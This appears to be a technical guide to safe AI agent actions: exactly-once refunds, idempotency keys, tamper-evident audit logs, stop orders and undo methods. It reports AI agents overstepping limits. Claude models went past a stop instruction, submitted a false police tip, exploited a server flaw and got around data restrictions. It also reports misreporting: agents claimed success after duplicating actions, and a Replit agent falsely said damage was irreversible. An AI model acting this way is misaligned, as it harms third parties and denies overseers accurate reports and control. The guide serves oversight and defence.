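Checking Stripe's list of refunds can also mislead, because the list may be empty while the request is still waiting in a queue. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking removes this risk if the provider cannot recognise a repeated request. Li compares a case in which the request never runs with one in which it runs late. Every lookup gives the same result in both cases until the late request takes effect and becomes visible. A shop that always gets the refund done in the first case must resend the request at some point, so it will also resend it in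 the second.

For example, if the shop always resends within ten minutes and new refunds take two minutes to appear in the list, any request that takes effect more than 12 minutes after the timeout will produce a second refund. If the provider guaranteed that no request could take effect more than ten minutes after a timeout, the shop could wait 12 minutes and then trust the list. Few APIs document such a limit, according to Li.

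### Requests that are harmless to repeat

The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by using requests that it can safely repeat. In HTTP, whether a request is repeatable depends partly on its method (the kind of request). Safe methods such as GET only retrieve information. PUT, which replaces whatever is at an address, and DELETE are idempotent, so repeating them has no further intended effect. POST and PATCH are not guaranteed to be idempotent, as MDN's *Idempotent* explains. A refund is normally a POST, because each request creates a new refund.

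RFC 9110 restricts automatic retries for this reason. According to ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, the standard tells programs not to automatically retry a request such as a POST unless they know that repeating it is safe or can detect that the first attempt never took effect. Proxies, which pass requests between the two sides, must never retry such requests automatically. Otherwise, a proxy could cause a second refund by repeating a request that the shop's software had sent only once.

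Even an idempotent request can do damage if something changes between attempts. Suppose the shop deletes a volume by its name, "orders-old", and gets no reply. A colleague then creates a new volume with the same name. Retrying the deletion would remove the new volume. The shop avoids this by identifying the volume with an ID that the provider never reuses.

### Copies the shop never sent

A TLS 1.3 feature called early data can cause duplicates even when the shop sends a request once. A new connection normally begins with a handshake, in which the two machines agree on keys. Software that has recently connected to the same server can send a request with its first message, without waiting for the handshake to finish. An attacker on the network can't read or change the request, but can copy it and deliver it to another of the provider's servers. Rescorla requires each server to accept the same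 early data at most once, but a provider with several servers can still process it several times.

*Using Early Data in HTTP* (RFC 8470; Thomson, Nottingham and Tarreau, 2018) therefore forbids programs to send anything but safe methods as early data, so a refund has to wait until the handshake finishes. A server that receives a risky request too soon can delay it until then, or reply with status 425, "Too Early", so that the program resends it after the handshake.

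These rules deal with copies made by an attacker, but they don't help if the shop itself sends the refund again over a new connection. Rescorla leaves that to the application, and says that any application whose programs retry requests already needs a way to handle duplicates.

### Idempotency keys

Many payment companies use idempotency keys for this. The shop attaches a unique key to the refund request and sends the same key whenever it repeats the request. The provider stores the keys it has seen, so it can recognise a repeat and return the original result without issuing another refund.

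Suppose, as before, that the customer paid 5,000 euros and returned one item worth 480, so a second refund would still fit within the original payment. Stripe issued the first refund, but the shop never received the reply.

| What the shop sends next | What Stripe does | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, without a key either time | Treats it as a new refund | 960 euros |
| The same request with the same key | Returns the first result | 480 euros |
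| The same request with the same key, after Stripe has discarded the key | Treats it as a new refund | 960 euros |
| The same request with a new key | Treats it as a new refund | 960 euros |

If the first request had never arrived, the customer would have received 480 euros in all four cases, so a developer who tests only with lost requests won't be able to tell a good retry from a bad one.

An IETF working group is trying to standardise the practice in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026). The latest draft is dated 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. Its wording on how a server should answer a repeat of a completed request is still open for discussion. Stripe and Adyen already use a header with the proposed name, while PayPal uses a different name and Square recommends putting the key in the body of the request.

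Under the draft, a server that receives a key it already knows should respond in one of three ways.

- If the original request has finished, it gives a response consistent with that request having been completed.
- If the original request is still running, it replies with status 409, and the program can try again later without changing anything.
- If the details differ from the original request, it replies with status 422. An agent that changed 480 euros to 4,800 on its second attempt would get this error.

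Under the draft, each provider decides how long to keep keys and should publish the period. The shop should record when it first sent a request and stop relying on the key before that period ends. It should also check that the provider supports keys, since a provider that doesn't may ignore them. The shop can test this by sending the same refund twice with one key in the provider's test environment.

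The shop's software has to create the key, save it before the first attempt and keep the language model from changing it. The software shouldn't compute the key from the request itself, because identical refunds would then share a key. A customer who returns two identical items at 480 euros each is owed two refunds, but the second would get the first one's result and never go out.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured this trade-off in agents that write blocks of code containing several API calls. When a block fails partway through, the agent rewrites it and carries on, sometimes repeating calls that had already worked. In a sample of 200 suspected cases across ten models, 145 were real partial executions. Of the recoveries, 30 did harm, and two thirds of those duplicated an effect. Keys computed from the content would have recognised every harmful call in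 only 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. They would also have matched calls that the task required in 30 cases.

A better source for the key is the business event behind the refund. If the shop numbers each returned item separately and allows one refund per number, refunds for two identical items get different keys, while a repeated request reuses the original key.

### What agents do when a reply is missing

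Li tested how well agents cope without such help. The tests covered 25,930 runs of nine recent models in simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work, where Li deliberately introduced faults. The results depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Runs in which the strongest models duplicated an action |
|---|---|
| The action took effect but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent checked | 56% |
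| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

After a lost reply, the strongest models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. Weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the agent sent a second request. Li's proof covers this case, so a more capable model can't fix it by checking more carefully.

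Keys helped much more. Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key. With no other change, agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. When software attached the keys for the agent, 99% of runs completed every action exactly once.

These rates describe what happens after a fault and don't measure how often faults occur. The agents were also told to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the weaker and faster models produced markedly more duplicates, but the strongest were unaffected.

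### Six states for one refund

To handle a missing reply correctly, the shop's software has to record what is known about each refund. Schrock's proposed architecture includes six states suited to this.

| State | What it means for the refund |
|---|---|
| Reserved | The gate has set the manager's approval aside for this refund, so no other process can use it |
| Invoked | The request has started to leave for Stripe, or may have |
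| Executed | Authenticated evidence, such as Stripe's reply, shows that the refund took place |
| Failed | Authenticated evidence shows that it did not, for example because Stripe refused it |
| Indeterminate | The refund may have taken place, and the evidence doesn't settle it |
| Reconciled | Stripe's records have settled an indeterminate refund one way or the other |

If a timeout, lost connection or crash occurs after invocation, the refund is indeterminate, not failed, because it may have gone through. The approval still counts as used, so the agent can't retry the refund with it.

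The shop's own software may also crash just before or just after it sends the refund request. Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, requires software to save a record of the intended action before any part of the request leaves. If the software restarts and finds such a record without an outcome, it must mark the refund as indeterminate. The shop will sometimes look up a refund it never requested, but that costs far less than paying a refund twice.

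To reconcile a refund, the shop needs an authenticated answer from Stripe that matches the payment, the amount and the shop's own reference. An unsigned notice that appears to come from Stripe isn't enough. The customer's report that no money has arrived doesn't show that the refund failed, since a card refund takes days to reach her.

Schrock and Li disagree about whether the shop may resend a request while its outcome is unknown. Schrock forbids software to resend it just because time has run out or the agent has asked again. Li proves that resending a request with the same key until a reply arrives produces the effect exactly once, provided the service never runs a request with that key twice. That condition holds only until the provider discards the key.

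Repeating the request with the same key can resolve a case that a lookup can't, because the repeat does no harm even if the first request is still on its way. But if the first request never arrived, the repeat issues the refund now, and a colleague may have already paid the customer by bank transfer. After an outage of a few minutes, the shop should check again that the refund is still due, then repeat the request with the same key. If the key may have expired, or the approval has expired, Schrock's stricter rule is safer.

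### When an agent forgets what it has done

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that the program can restore after a crash. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent issues a refund at 10:01, and the program crashes at 10:02. When the program restores the checkpoint, the agent continues from its 10:00 state, which has no record of the refund, even though the money has already been sent.

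An ordinary program that repeats its steps usually sends the same request with the same reference, so the provider can recognise the repeat. A language model writes the request again and may give it a new reference. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers 500 dollars, crashes, and transfers 500 more under a new reference number, so the bank treats the two payments as unrelated. Setting the model to its most predictable mode doesn't reliably prevent this, since small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

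In tests with one model and simulated services, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate, while the ten that didn't restore one produced none. The tests are too small and artificial to show how common the problem is, but Zheng and colleagues also found user reports of repeated actions or related faults for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

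The researchers propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restoration, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier one, the software would return the saved reply. If it differs in an important way, such as a new recipient, the software would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not yet built this system, and the second model could make mistakes, such as treating a legitimate second refund as a repeat.

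The shop can use a simpler check if it already keys refunds to the numbers of returned items. The list of numbers and keys has to be in a database that the checkpoint doesn't restore. When the agent asks for the refund again, the software finds the existing refund under that number and returns the earlier result. The gate also needs its own list of used approvals, because a restored agent may still hold an approval it has already used, and the signature on it will still be valid.

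### Recovering from a missing reply

For the refund, the whole procedure runs in this order.

1. Before sending anything, save the refund's details, the number of the returned item, the idempotency key and the approval, and mark the approval as used. If the save fails, don't send the request.
2. Send the request once. Turn off automatic retries in the software underneath, unless they reuse the key. In Li's tests, automatic retries that the agent couldn't see reduced the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%.
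3. If Stripe replies, record the refund as executed or failed. If the reply says only that Stripe has accepted the request for later processing, keep the case open.
4. If no reply arrives, mark the refund as indeterminate. Block any other refund for the same item, and hold the email to the customer.
5. Look for the refund in Stripe's records, using the shop's own reference if Stripe stores it. Don't rely on the amount alone, because another refund may have the same one. Check that the lookup uses the live account and not the test account.
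6. If the refund is there, record it as executed and release the email. If Stripe's records prove that it never happened and can't still happen, record it as failed.
7. If the lookup finds nothing, the refund is still indeterminate. While the key and the approval are valid, check that the customer is still owed the money and repeat the identical request with the same key.
8. If the key or the approval has expired, pass the case to a person, who can ask Stripe.
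9. After a proven failure, treat any further attempt as a new refund with a new key and a new approval.

Deleting the volume is easier. The shop can look up the volume by its ID and retry the deletion if the volume still exists and is still unused.

The email may be harder, because some email services don't accept a key and their record of sent messages can lag. In Li's simulated mail service, a new message took two minutes to appear in a search. If the shop still can't tell after waiting, it has to risk sending either two emails or none. Sending two is usually better, but the second should include the refund's reference number so that the customer doesn't expect two refunds totaling 960 euros.

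### Signs that the procedure is failing

An agent's own reports won't reveal most duplicates. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action. The shop should instead compare Stripe's refunds with its list of returned items every day. If an item has two refunds, the second is a duplicate. A refund with no matching item probably reached Stripe by a path that bypasses the gate.

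The shop should also track how many refunds are indeterminate and how old the oldest one is. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 refunds a day and one in 500 loses its reply, which produces two new cases a day. If staff settle only one a day, 30 cases will be open after a month, and at 480 euros each the shop won't know how much of 14,400 euros it has paid out. A steadily growing list usually means that the lookup isn't working or that nobody is responsible for the list. A sudden jump suggests an outage at Stripe, and the agent should stop issuing refunds until it is over.

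Error codes give earlier warnings. Repeated 422 errors mean that something, possibly the agent, is changing the request details between attempts. A 409 that doesn't clear means the original request is stuck. If refunds keep appearing in Stripe's records after a lookup has found nothing, requests are taking effect later than the shop assumed, and it should wait longer before treating an empty result as evidence that a refund didn't run.

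## Keep records that show what was approved and what happened

The shop needs a separate record of each step in a refund, and a later record should never overwrite an earlier one. The daily comparison with Stripe's records will eventually turn up a refund that nobody at the shop can explain. Someone will then have to find out whether a manager approved it, what the gate sent, what Stripe did and whether anyone has since reversed it. A single row marked "refunded" doesn't show these details.

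### Five records for one refund

Suppose Stripe issues the refund but its reply gets lost. Half an hour later, the manager learns that a colleague has already paid the customer by bank transfer, and cancels the refund while Stripe still allows it. The shop's log could then contain these records.

| No. | Time | Written by | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 10:00:12 | Manager's phone | Approval of a 480.00-euro refund on one payment, for returned item 2093; action digest; policy version; expiry at 10:15:12; manager's signature |
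| 302 | 10:02:40 | Gate | Attempt under approval 301; digest of the outgoing request; idempotency key; name and version of the agent |
| 303 | 10:03:10 | Gate | No reply to attempt 302 after 30 seconds; outcome indeterminate |
| 304 | 10:06:05 | Lookup program | Outcome of attempt 302; Stripe's reference, amount, status and time, copied from the live account |
| 305 | 10:41:30 | Lookup program | Reversal of refund 304; who cancelled it and why; Stripe's new status |

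Without record 303, someone reading the log a month later couldn't tell a lost reply from a crashed logging program. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, calls such an entry a negative observation. It is evidence only that the gate had received no reply by 10:03:10.

If the gate wrote all five records, one bug or one stolen password could falsify the whole history. Abak does not count a record as independent if the party it is supposed to check can rewrite it. Giving the second program a different name or signing key doesn't make its records independent if the same people control both programs. Record 304 is useful in a dispute mainly because it includes Stripe's reference, which lets an auditor with access to the account look up the refund again.

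### What logs and timestamps prove

An ordinary log file is weak evidence. Each line shows that some program or person with write access put it there, with a time from the machine's own clock. An administrator or an agent with access to the file can later change the line without leaving a trace.

A trusted timestamp gives better evidence of the date. Under RFC 3161, an IETF standard from 2001, the shop sends a record's digest to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. This proves the record existed by then. The record could be older, and the event it describes may have happened at another time or not at all. The authority sees only the digest, so the shop could get timestamps for two contradictory records and later produce whichever suited it.

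An append-only log makes that kind of selection harder, because outsiders can detect when someone removes or changes an entry. Such logs usually rely on a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of all entries, pair by pair, into a single digest called the root. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for catching wrongly issued website certificates, works this way.

Here is a small tree containing only records 301, 302, 304 and 305, whose digests are 2150, 6308, 4417 and 9026. In place of SHA-256, it again uses a toy hash, which combines two digests by multiplying the left one by 31, adding the right one and keeping the last four digits.

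- Records 301 and 302 give 2150 × 31 + 6308 = 72,958, so their combined digest is 2958.
- Records 304 and 305 give 4417 × 31 + 9026 = 145,953, so their combined digest is 5953.
- The two results give 2958 × 31 + 5953 = 97,651, so the root is 7651.

An auditor who has record 304 and the root can check that the record is in the log without seeing the other three. The proof consists of two digests, 9026 and 2958. The auditor computes the digest of record 304, combines it with 9026 to get 5953, then combines 2958 with that to get 7651, which matches the root. If someone had altered record 304 so that its digest was 4418, the same steps would give 7682. Each additional digest doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs only 20 digests.

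The auditor must get the root from somewhere the shop can't change it. Otherwise the shop could alter record 304, rebuild the tree and hand over the new root. Sending each day's root to an outside party prevents this. The party that runs the log could also show one tree to the shop and another to the auditor. The shop and the auditor would discover this by comparing roots. A related proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's.

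An outside service can run the log. In June, the IETF published a standard architecture for such services, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to notarisation. The shop signs a statement, such as record 304, and submits it. The service checks the statement against a registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline. Every service has to support inclusion proofs like the one above, but consistency proofs are optional, so the shop should ask for them before choosing a service.

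Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard for software supply chains, where a typical statement is a security report on a program. The standard also allows other kinds of statement, and Abak cites an individual draft that adapts it to agents' actions.

### False entries and missing ones

None of these methods can establish that an entry is true. Suppose Stripe refuses the refund, but a bug in the shop's software records it as executed. The shop signs that record, a timestamping authority dates it and a SCITT service issues a receipt. Every check on the record will succeed for years, even though the customer never got her money back. The SCITT service could not have caught the error, because it applies its policy to the information attached to a statement and may not be able to read the statement itself. Birkholz and colleagues accept that transparency does not stop a dishonest signer, but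 it does leave evidence that the signer can't later withdraw.

An agent can also be mistaken about what it did. In one evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a web form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A log based on the agent's own account would probably have shown that it stopped in time.

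A missing entry is harder to detect than a false one, because a Merkle tree protects only the entries that somebody submits. If the shop's log covered only the agent's specialised tools and the agent deleted a volume with curl, as happened at PocketOS, every proof would pass even though the deletion was not in the log. To find it, the shop would have to compare its log with Railway's records.

### Whether an order to stop reached the agent

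The shop also needs records of the instructions it sends to its own software, especially when it tries to stop an agent. Suppose that at 14:00 the shop discovers that the agent has misread the refund policy, and the manager orders all refunds to stop. The gate and a separate program that sends refunds left in a queue after an outage both have to apply the order. The gate replies that it has received and applied the order, but the queue program doesn't reply.

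Abak wrote the draft for this situation. Under its rules, the shop can record that the order reached the gate, but not that refunds have stopped. It can't record that the order failed to reach the queue program either, because the network may have lost the reply. Until someone finds out, the shop should assume that the queue program is still sending money.

The gate's reply is also only the gate's own report. Stripe's records would be better evidence that the order worked, if they contained no refunds from the gate after the stop. The shop must not relabel a refund that left at 13:59 as blocked just because the stop came a minute later. If a refund had passed an earlier check but not yet left, the gate could still block it, and the log should then show that the refund passed the check and was later blocked.

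Abak counts one delivery for each program that must obey an order, and requires the confirmed, failed and unconfirmed deliveries to add up to the number expected. If the shop sends 12 stop orders in a year to two programs each, it expects 24 deliveries. A report of 20 confirmed, one failed and three unconfirmed accounts for all of them. If the total is 23, a delivery is missing from the report. The shop has to list the expected deliveries before looking at the replies. If it builds the list from the replies, the three unconfirmed deliveries never appear, and the stop procedure looks more reliable than it is.

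Even 24 out of 24 confirmations would cover only the two programs on the list, so a forgotten script with its own Stripe key could keep issuing refunds.

One independent researcher wrote the draft, and the IETF has not adopted it. Its second version dates from September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027. The draft specifies what the evidence must include but does not define a format for it. The related software so far is experimental and covers only parts of the draft.

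A broader effort began in May, when Henk Birkholz, who also helped write the SCITT standard, and Mirja Kühlewind announced a draft architecture for auditing AI agents and proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT. One problem they list is that it is hard to trace an action to a particular user, agent and delegation of authority, especially when the action crosses several organisations. The group would define common data formats for audit records and extend protocols such as HTTP and OAuth to carry them, but would leave auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

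Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted the draft on 18 May, four days before the deadline for requesting a session to discuss a possible new group. The group existed only as a proposed charter, on which they wanted comments. The first version of the draft was valid until November at the latest. The shop can't yet build on a common standard for agents' audit records, so it will have to choose its own format.

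### A false police tip and a late discovery

Even a complete log doesn't help undo an action if nobody reads it before the reversal window closes. Railway holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a daily review is soon enough. If the shop reviews its log only once a week and deletions happen at random times, about 29% of the deleted volumes are still recoverable at the review, those deleted in the last two days.

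In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic (2026) described actions by its Claude models that took far longer to discover. They included exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

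One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that the model used the page's form to write that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area. According to Search Engine Journal, the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

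*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic notified them nine days later, on 7 October. Both had held a record all along: Anthropic had the transcript of the model's run, and the police had the tip itself. But the model had left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had nothing to connect the tip to an AI company. They found it in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them.

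Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, while the police called the delay "unacceptable", and both can be right. The tip did little harm because it went to spam and never reached investigators. But Anthropic had no part in that, and its reviewers would have taken just as long to find a tip that detectives had acted on. If the model had deleted a Railway volume instead, it would have become unrecoverable 70 days before anyone noticed.

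Comparing actions with approvals would have been much quicker than reading transcripts for signs of trouble. If Anthropic's software had logged every form submission and required an approval for each, a daily search for unapproved submissions would have found the tip within a day.

US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That should shorten the nine days but can do little about the 72. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that avoids the delay altogether. It watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access, then blocks the action before the tool call runs and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's newer measures blocked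 every case in the October report in the company's own tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how many new ones the measures would miss.

### How gaps in the records show

The shop can detect missing records by numbering them in order, so that a jump from 302 to 304 shows that one is missing. An approval that expired without an attempt is usually harmless, but an attempt without an approval means that an action bypassed the approval gate. An attempt with neither an outcome nor an indeterminate mark suggests that the software crashed. The software can also record the number of actions so far every hour, even if that number hasn't changed, so that the shop can tell an hour without actions from a broken logger.

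Investigators can also miss incidents if they don't search all the relevant records. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest from April. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January.

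Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial pass over about 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further case of similar severity. The earlier search had relied on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests were connected to the internet, and a mistake about those connections had caused the incidents. The shop would repeat that error if it looked for unapproved refunds only in the gate's own log.

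### Privacy and how long to keep records

Detailed records of an agent's work contain a lot of information about other people. The shop's transcripts include customers' messages, and its refund records show who returned what. Abak recommends leaving prompts, model context and personal data out of the evidence by default, using pseudonyms where possible, and storing separately the list that links them to real people. For the refund, the log needs the number of the returned item but not the customer's name.

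Someone can sometimes work out a record's contents from its digest. If they know the other details of a refund, they could find the amount by computing the digest for every possible amount up to 10,000 euros and checking which one matches. There are only a million such amounts, counted in cents, so this would take seconds. To prevent such guessing, the shop can add a long random value to the record before computing the digest, and keep that value secret.

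This also makes it easier to delete records, which is otherwise difficult with an append-only log. The shop puts only the digest in the log and keeps the record and its random value in an ordinary database. When the retention period ends, it deletes the record and the random value. The digest stays in the tree, so the proofs for other records still work, but nobody can use it to recover the customer's details.

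The five refund records are short, and the shop should keep them for as long as anyone could dispute the refund. Full transcripts are more intrusive, which is a reason to delete them sooner. But Anthropic found the January case about seven months later, and would have lost the evidence if it had deleted transcripts after 90 days. If the shop does delete transcripts after 90 days, it should record the deletion date and the range deleted, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake the gap for a period without incidents.

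## Undo an action that has already taken effect

When the shop finds a mistaken action in its records, it can roll back the affected system to an earlier state or compensate for the mistake with a new action. Rollback suits files and databases that the shop controls, but it can wipe out work that other people have done since. Once money or a message has left the shop, the shop can usually only compensate, and the compensating action can go wrong in the same ways as the original.

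### Find out what can still be restored

An agent may wrongly claim that its mistake can't be undone, as the Replit agent did about Jason Lemkin's database. An owner who believes this may stop looking for a way to undo the damage while it is still possible. They may also start rebuilding on the damaged system, which makes it harder to restore later.

Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the company fixed the problem by making its agent search Replit's documentation. Searching helps only if the documentation covers the interface the agent used. For example, Railway's page on volumes described a 48-hour window that did not apply to the API at the time.

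The shop should therefore stop the agent from making further changes, then check the saved copies and the reversal window for itself. Some companies sell tools for undoing agents' actions. In August 2025 Rubrik released a "rewind" feature that takes snapshots of the systems agents work on and can restore files, databases, settings and code. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

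### When restoring the old state erases later work

Suppose the shop saves a snapshot of its database every night at 02:00. At 14:00 the agent sets the wrong price on 200 products, and at 15:00 somebody notices. Restoring the whole snapshot would correct the prices but delete 13 hours of orders, or 520 orders at 40 an hour. It would do better to load the snapshot into a separate database and copy back only the 200 prices.

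Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. In some tests, someone else edited the file after the agent did. The researchers tried each method in four situations, on four versions of the file with different characters and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. All four versions gave the same results.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
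|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edited a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone for a person to decide | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone for a person to decide | Leaves the file alone for a person to decide |
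| No saved copy existed | The software had withheld the agent's edit | The same | The same |

A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit to a file while keeping changes made since. It compares the file before the edit, just after it, and as it is now. Suppose an agent changes a shop's returns policy from 30 days to 3, and an employee then corrects the phone number in another paragraph. The comparison separates the two changes, so the software can restore "30 days" and keep the corrected phone number.

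If the colleague had instead changed "3 days" to "14 days", the edits would overlap. The colleague may have chosen 14 deliberately or been trying to fix the agent's mistake without knowing the original figure. The three versions of the file don't show which, so a person has to decide.

Even a merge without overlapping changes can produce nonsense. If the colleague had added "send the parcel within these 3 days" further down, the merged policy would contradict itself. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language, gives a similar example. One command installs a software package, and a later command installs a second package that needs it. Undoing only the first command breaks the second package, even though the two commands may have changed different files. To detect such conflicts, the system would have to trace which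 files each program reads as well as which it changes.

### Undo commands that undo the wrong thing

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program. They ran 16 scenarios with two sets of test data each, which gave 32 observations. Some standard ways to undo a change failed in ordinary conditions.

In Git, a commit is a saved set of changes, and the documented undo moves the project back by one commit. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had committed afterwards, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. A simple guard prevented this by blocking the command unless the agent's commit was still the latest. The undo also failed if the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work. It restored the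 files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

The SQLite tests show why comparing the database with its starting state isn't enough to verify an undo. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so the comparison would have passed, but the other person's row was gone.

When the agent changed an existing row, the database committed the change before the tool replied, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. A conditional reverse update worked better. For one of the shop's wrong prices, it would set the price back to 480 euros only if it was still 48. In the tests, such updates restored the row and preserved later changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the update did nothing.

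In web browsers, what comes back also depends on where the page had saved it. The researchers ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, then repeated them all. When a page saved every keystroke to the browser's local storage, the full draft returned in all three browsers, even if the user opened the page afresh. Opening the page afresh brought back only the first edit if that was all the page had saved, and gave an empty box if it had saved nothing.

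These tests show that an undo must meet two separate requirements, removing the mistake and keeping the legitimate work that followed. All of them used small, artificial examples in which the later edits came one at a time, so they don't show how often undo commands fail in practice or what happens if someone edits a file while the software is restoring it.

### Undoing a sequence of steps

A refund usually involves several systems, and no single snapshot covers them all. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a related problem in databases, where a long transaction holds on to data that shorter ones need. It proposes dividing the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, that can run between other transactions. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps.

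A successful three-step saga runs the steps T₁, T₂, T₃. If T₃ fails, the sequence becomes T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁, where C₂ and C₁ are the compensations for T₂ and T₁. T₃ needs no compensation as long as it really had no effect.

Compensations run in reverse order because a later step may build on an earlier one. Suppose one step cuts a price from 100 euros to 90 and the next cuts it from 90 to 80. Undoing the second step and then the first sets the price to 90 and then back to the original 100. Undoing them in the original order would set it to 100 and then leave it at 90.

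For the refund, the saga might look like this.

| Step | Action | Compensation | What the compensation can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the order as refunded in the shop's database | Mark the refund as cancelled and give the reason | Anything staff did because the order said "refunded" |
| 2 | Refund 480 euros through Stripe | Cancel the refund by hand, or ask the customer to return the money | A refund that Stripe will no longer cancel, if the customer won't pay it back |
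| 3 | Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer's having read the first email |

If Stripe refuses the refund at step 2, the shop only has to correct its own database, and the customer never hears about it. If the email fails at step 3, a strict saga would cancel the refund. That would be a poor choice because the customer is owed the money and the shop can retry the email.

The hard case is when all three steps have succeeded. At 10:20 the manager discovers that the returned item belonged to someone else, so the refund went to the wrong customer. No compensation can recall the email. If the shop undid the steps in strict reverse order, it would send a correction first and then try to cancel the refund. But if the correction says "we have cancelled your refund" and Stripe no longer accepts a cancellation, the shop will have sent two false emails. The shop should try to cancel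 the refund first, wait for the result, and then tell the customer what happened.

Unlike an ordinary database transaction, a saga also exposes its unfinished work. Between steps 1 and 2, anyone who opens the order sees "refunded" although no money has moved. A colleague might then tell the customer to expect the payment. The shop can avoid this by setting the status to "refund in progress" first and changing it to "refunded" only after Stripe confirms the refund.

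### Prepare the undo before acting

Many compensations need information that the original action destroys. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes a whole database, leaving nothing from which to reconstruct its contents. Their system, CoAgent, therefore requires each tool that changes something to have three parts.

1. **Prepare** runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need. For the database, it saves a copy of the structure and all the rows.
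2. **Execute** carries out the action.
3. **Reverse** is a self-contained script that can restore the earlier state at any time until the agent's session commits.

When several agents change the same system in the wrong order, CoAgent uses reverse scripts to undo the misplaced changes, then applies them again in the right order. Some tools, such as those that send external email or make a payment, can't have a reverse script, so their makers mark them as unrecoverable. CoAgent doesn't run such a tool until every agent earlier in the order has finished, so it never has to take the action back.

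In one test, CoAgent began with no tools and built 25 while agents worked through 71 tasks on a Kubernetes cluster. Twelve of the tools changed something, and all 12 had a reverse script that could run. This result is encouraging for systems like Kubernetes, where software can usually save a setting and reapply it, but it is weaker evidence for organizations whose tools mostly call other companies' services.

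CoAgent deletes the saved data when the session commits, so its scripts can't undo a mistake noticed the next day. Gyawali and colleagues propose a system that keeps old data much longer. It writes changes directly to the real files and stores the old versions separately. Other programs can use the new files immediately, and the user can still undo one command later without undoing everything after it. The main limit is disk space, because the system discards the oldest versions when the reserved space is full. If the owner reserves 100 gigabytes and the agent's changes displace 5 gigabytes a day, the owner can undo about the last 20 days of work.

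This works only for files on the user's own machine. For outside services, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that providers write an undo routine for each call that can be undone. The reply to the original call would include an "undo context" with the deadline for undoing it, any other conditions, and the information needed to start. For example, a cloud provider might agree to delete a new server within an hour but not to refund the payment.

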